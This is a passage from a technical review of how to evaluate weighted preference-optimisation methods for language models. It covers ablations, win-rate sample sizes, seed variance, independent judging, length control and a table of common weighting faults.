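The filter and the weights each lowered accuracy when used alone, but using both gave slightly higher accuracy than using neither. The filter alone did badly because nearly all the pairs it kept contradicted the starting model, which trained the model to reverse its judgements even where they were right. The weights limited this by reducing the influence of the strongest contradictions. If the test had only removed the weights from the full method, they would have seemed to add 15.8 points, although the full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 points. A two-part method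 therefore needs to be tested with neither part, with each part alone, and with both.

A complex weight should also compete with a simple one, such as the fixed weight σ(βΔ) for noisy labels.

### How many prompts and training runs

The standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a win rate of 60%, this gives

√(0.24 / 30) = 8.9 points with 30 prompts, and √(0.24 / 800) = 1.7 points with 800.

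A 60% win rate has a 95% interval of about 42% to 78% when measured on 30 prompts, the size of each Gate-DPO comparison, and about 57% to 63% when measured on 800. If two models are equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 occurs in 36% of tests with 30 prompts, while a split of 480 to 320 would almost never occur. A test needs about 190 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, and about 780 to have the same chance of detecting one of 55%.

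Human evaluations are often too small by this standard. Li and colleagues asked two experts to compare trained models with the starting model on 50 prompts. OTPO won 62% and 64% of the comparisons and DPO won 46% and 50%, but each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The experts' judgements correlated at only 0.37.

Testing on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, as Li found for DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, this variation alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of 2.8 points. Training each version five times reduces it to 1.3 points. Using the same prompts and the same order of training data for every version can reduce the noise further.

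It is worth checking that different seeds produce different runs. If two loss curves match to the last digit, the runs are identical and count as only one. Li discovered that a fault in how the software passed seeds to its data sampler had made supposedly different runs identical, and several results in the paper still have a standard deviation of exactly 0.

### What to measure

The results should be judged independently of the importance score, so if a reward model set the weights, people or a model from another family should do the judging. A further check is whether the result holds when the scoring model changes. When Yao and colleagues replaced their evaluators or reworded the instructions, 71–85% of the selected responses stayed the same and the MT-Bench score stayed between 7.45 and 7.48. The result therefore doesn't depend on one evaluator's choices, although all the evaluators could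 share a bias.

The report should include both raw and length-controlled win rates, along with the average response length. The per-token log-probability of held-out chosen responses shows whether likelihood displacement has occurred. A test of diversity should include several responses to each prompt and use a measure that did not set the weights. Testing how a filter affects the variety of the training data also requires a random subset of the same size as a control. In the DMAPO study, self-BLEU, which measures repetition between responses, rose from 0.382 for the full data to 0.414 after filtering, but it was already 0.401 for the random subset.

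An average can hide what a weight does, so results should also be split by weight. This means computing the weights for a set of held-out pairs, dividing the pairs into a few bands from low to high weight, and comparing the full method with the constant-weight run in each band. The method is meant to produce gains in the high band, and this comparison shows whether they come with a large loss in the low band. Oh and colleagues similarly tested pairs on which the general reward model contradicted the local label separately. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the filter alone raised accuracy on these pairs from 27.4% to 63.0% but lowered accuracy on all pairs from 62.1% to 46.9%.

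### Common faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A few pairs or tokens dominate | Low effective sample size, jumps in the gradient norm | Clip the weights, then normalise again |
| The weights amplify noise | Weights change greatly when the scores are recomputed | Shrink weights towards 1 where scores are close |
| The weights favour length | Raw win rate rises but the length-controlled one doesn't | Equalise total token weight, or shuffle within length bands |
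| The model learns the scoring model's errors | Scores rise but an independent judge sees no gain | Change the scoring model and inspect high-weight examples |
| The weights change the step size | KL divergence differs from that of the constant-weight run | Match the mean weight and tune again |
| The gradient flows through the weight | Loss and mean weight fall while margins don't improve | Detach the weight |
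| The filter only shortens training | A random subset does as well | Match the number of examples and steps |

When Li and colleagues left out the normalisation step that fixes OTPO's total weight, the length-controlled win rate dropped from 53.4% to 26.4%, not far above the 22.9% before training. Without it, the total weight varied widely between pairs, and the gradient norm fluctuated with the total weight.

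It is harder to see when a few tokens dominate. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the model to judge which of two responses was better, then weighted each token by the attention it received from the verdict. At first, a response's opening token took 8–13% of the total weight, although it was usually part of a stock phrase. The team reset that token to the average weight, but their published averages still imply an effective sample size of only about 11 tokens in a typical chosen response of 269, with the heaviest token at about 33 times the average weight.

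Listing the heaviest tokens is a quick way to check for such problems. In this case they included "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". These words may decide the quality of a short answer, but the model may also attend to them because it has been asked for a verdict. The results are inconclusive. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 60.8%, against 49.0% for DPO, but the Arena-Hard score was slightly lower than DPO's. On the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the pattern was reversed. A run with the same weights shuffled within each response would show whether the attention scores contribute anything.

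GAW-PO's formula could amplify noise because it divides each score by the largest one in the same response. If every score in a response is close to zero, at least one token still gets a weight of 0.27 or 0.73, as it would in a response with strong conflicts. Adding a small constant to the divisor would keep such weights near 0.5. The team did not test this, but the scores already exist, so only the training run would need repeating.
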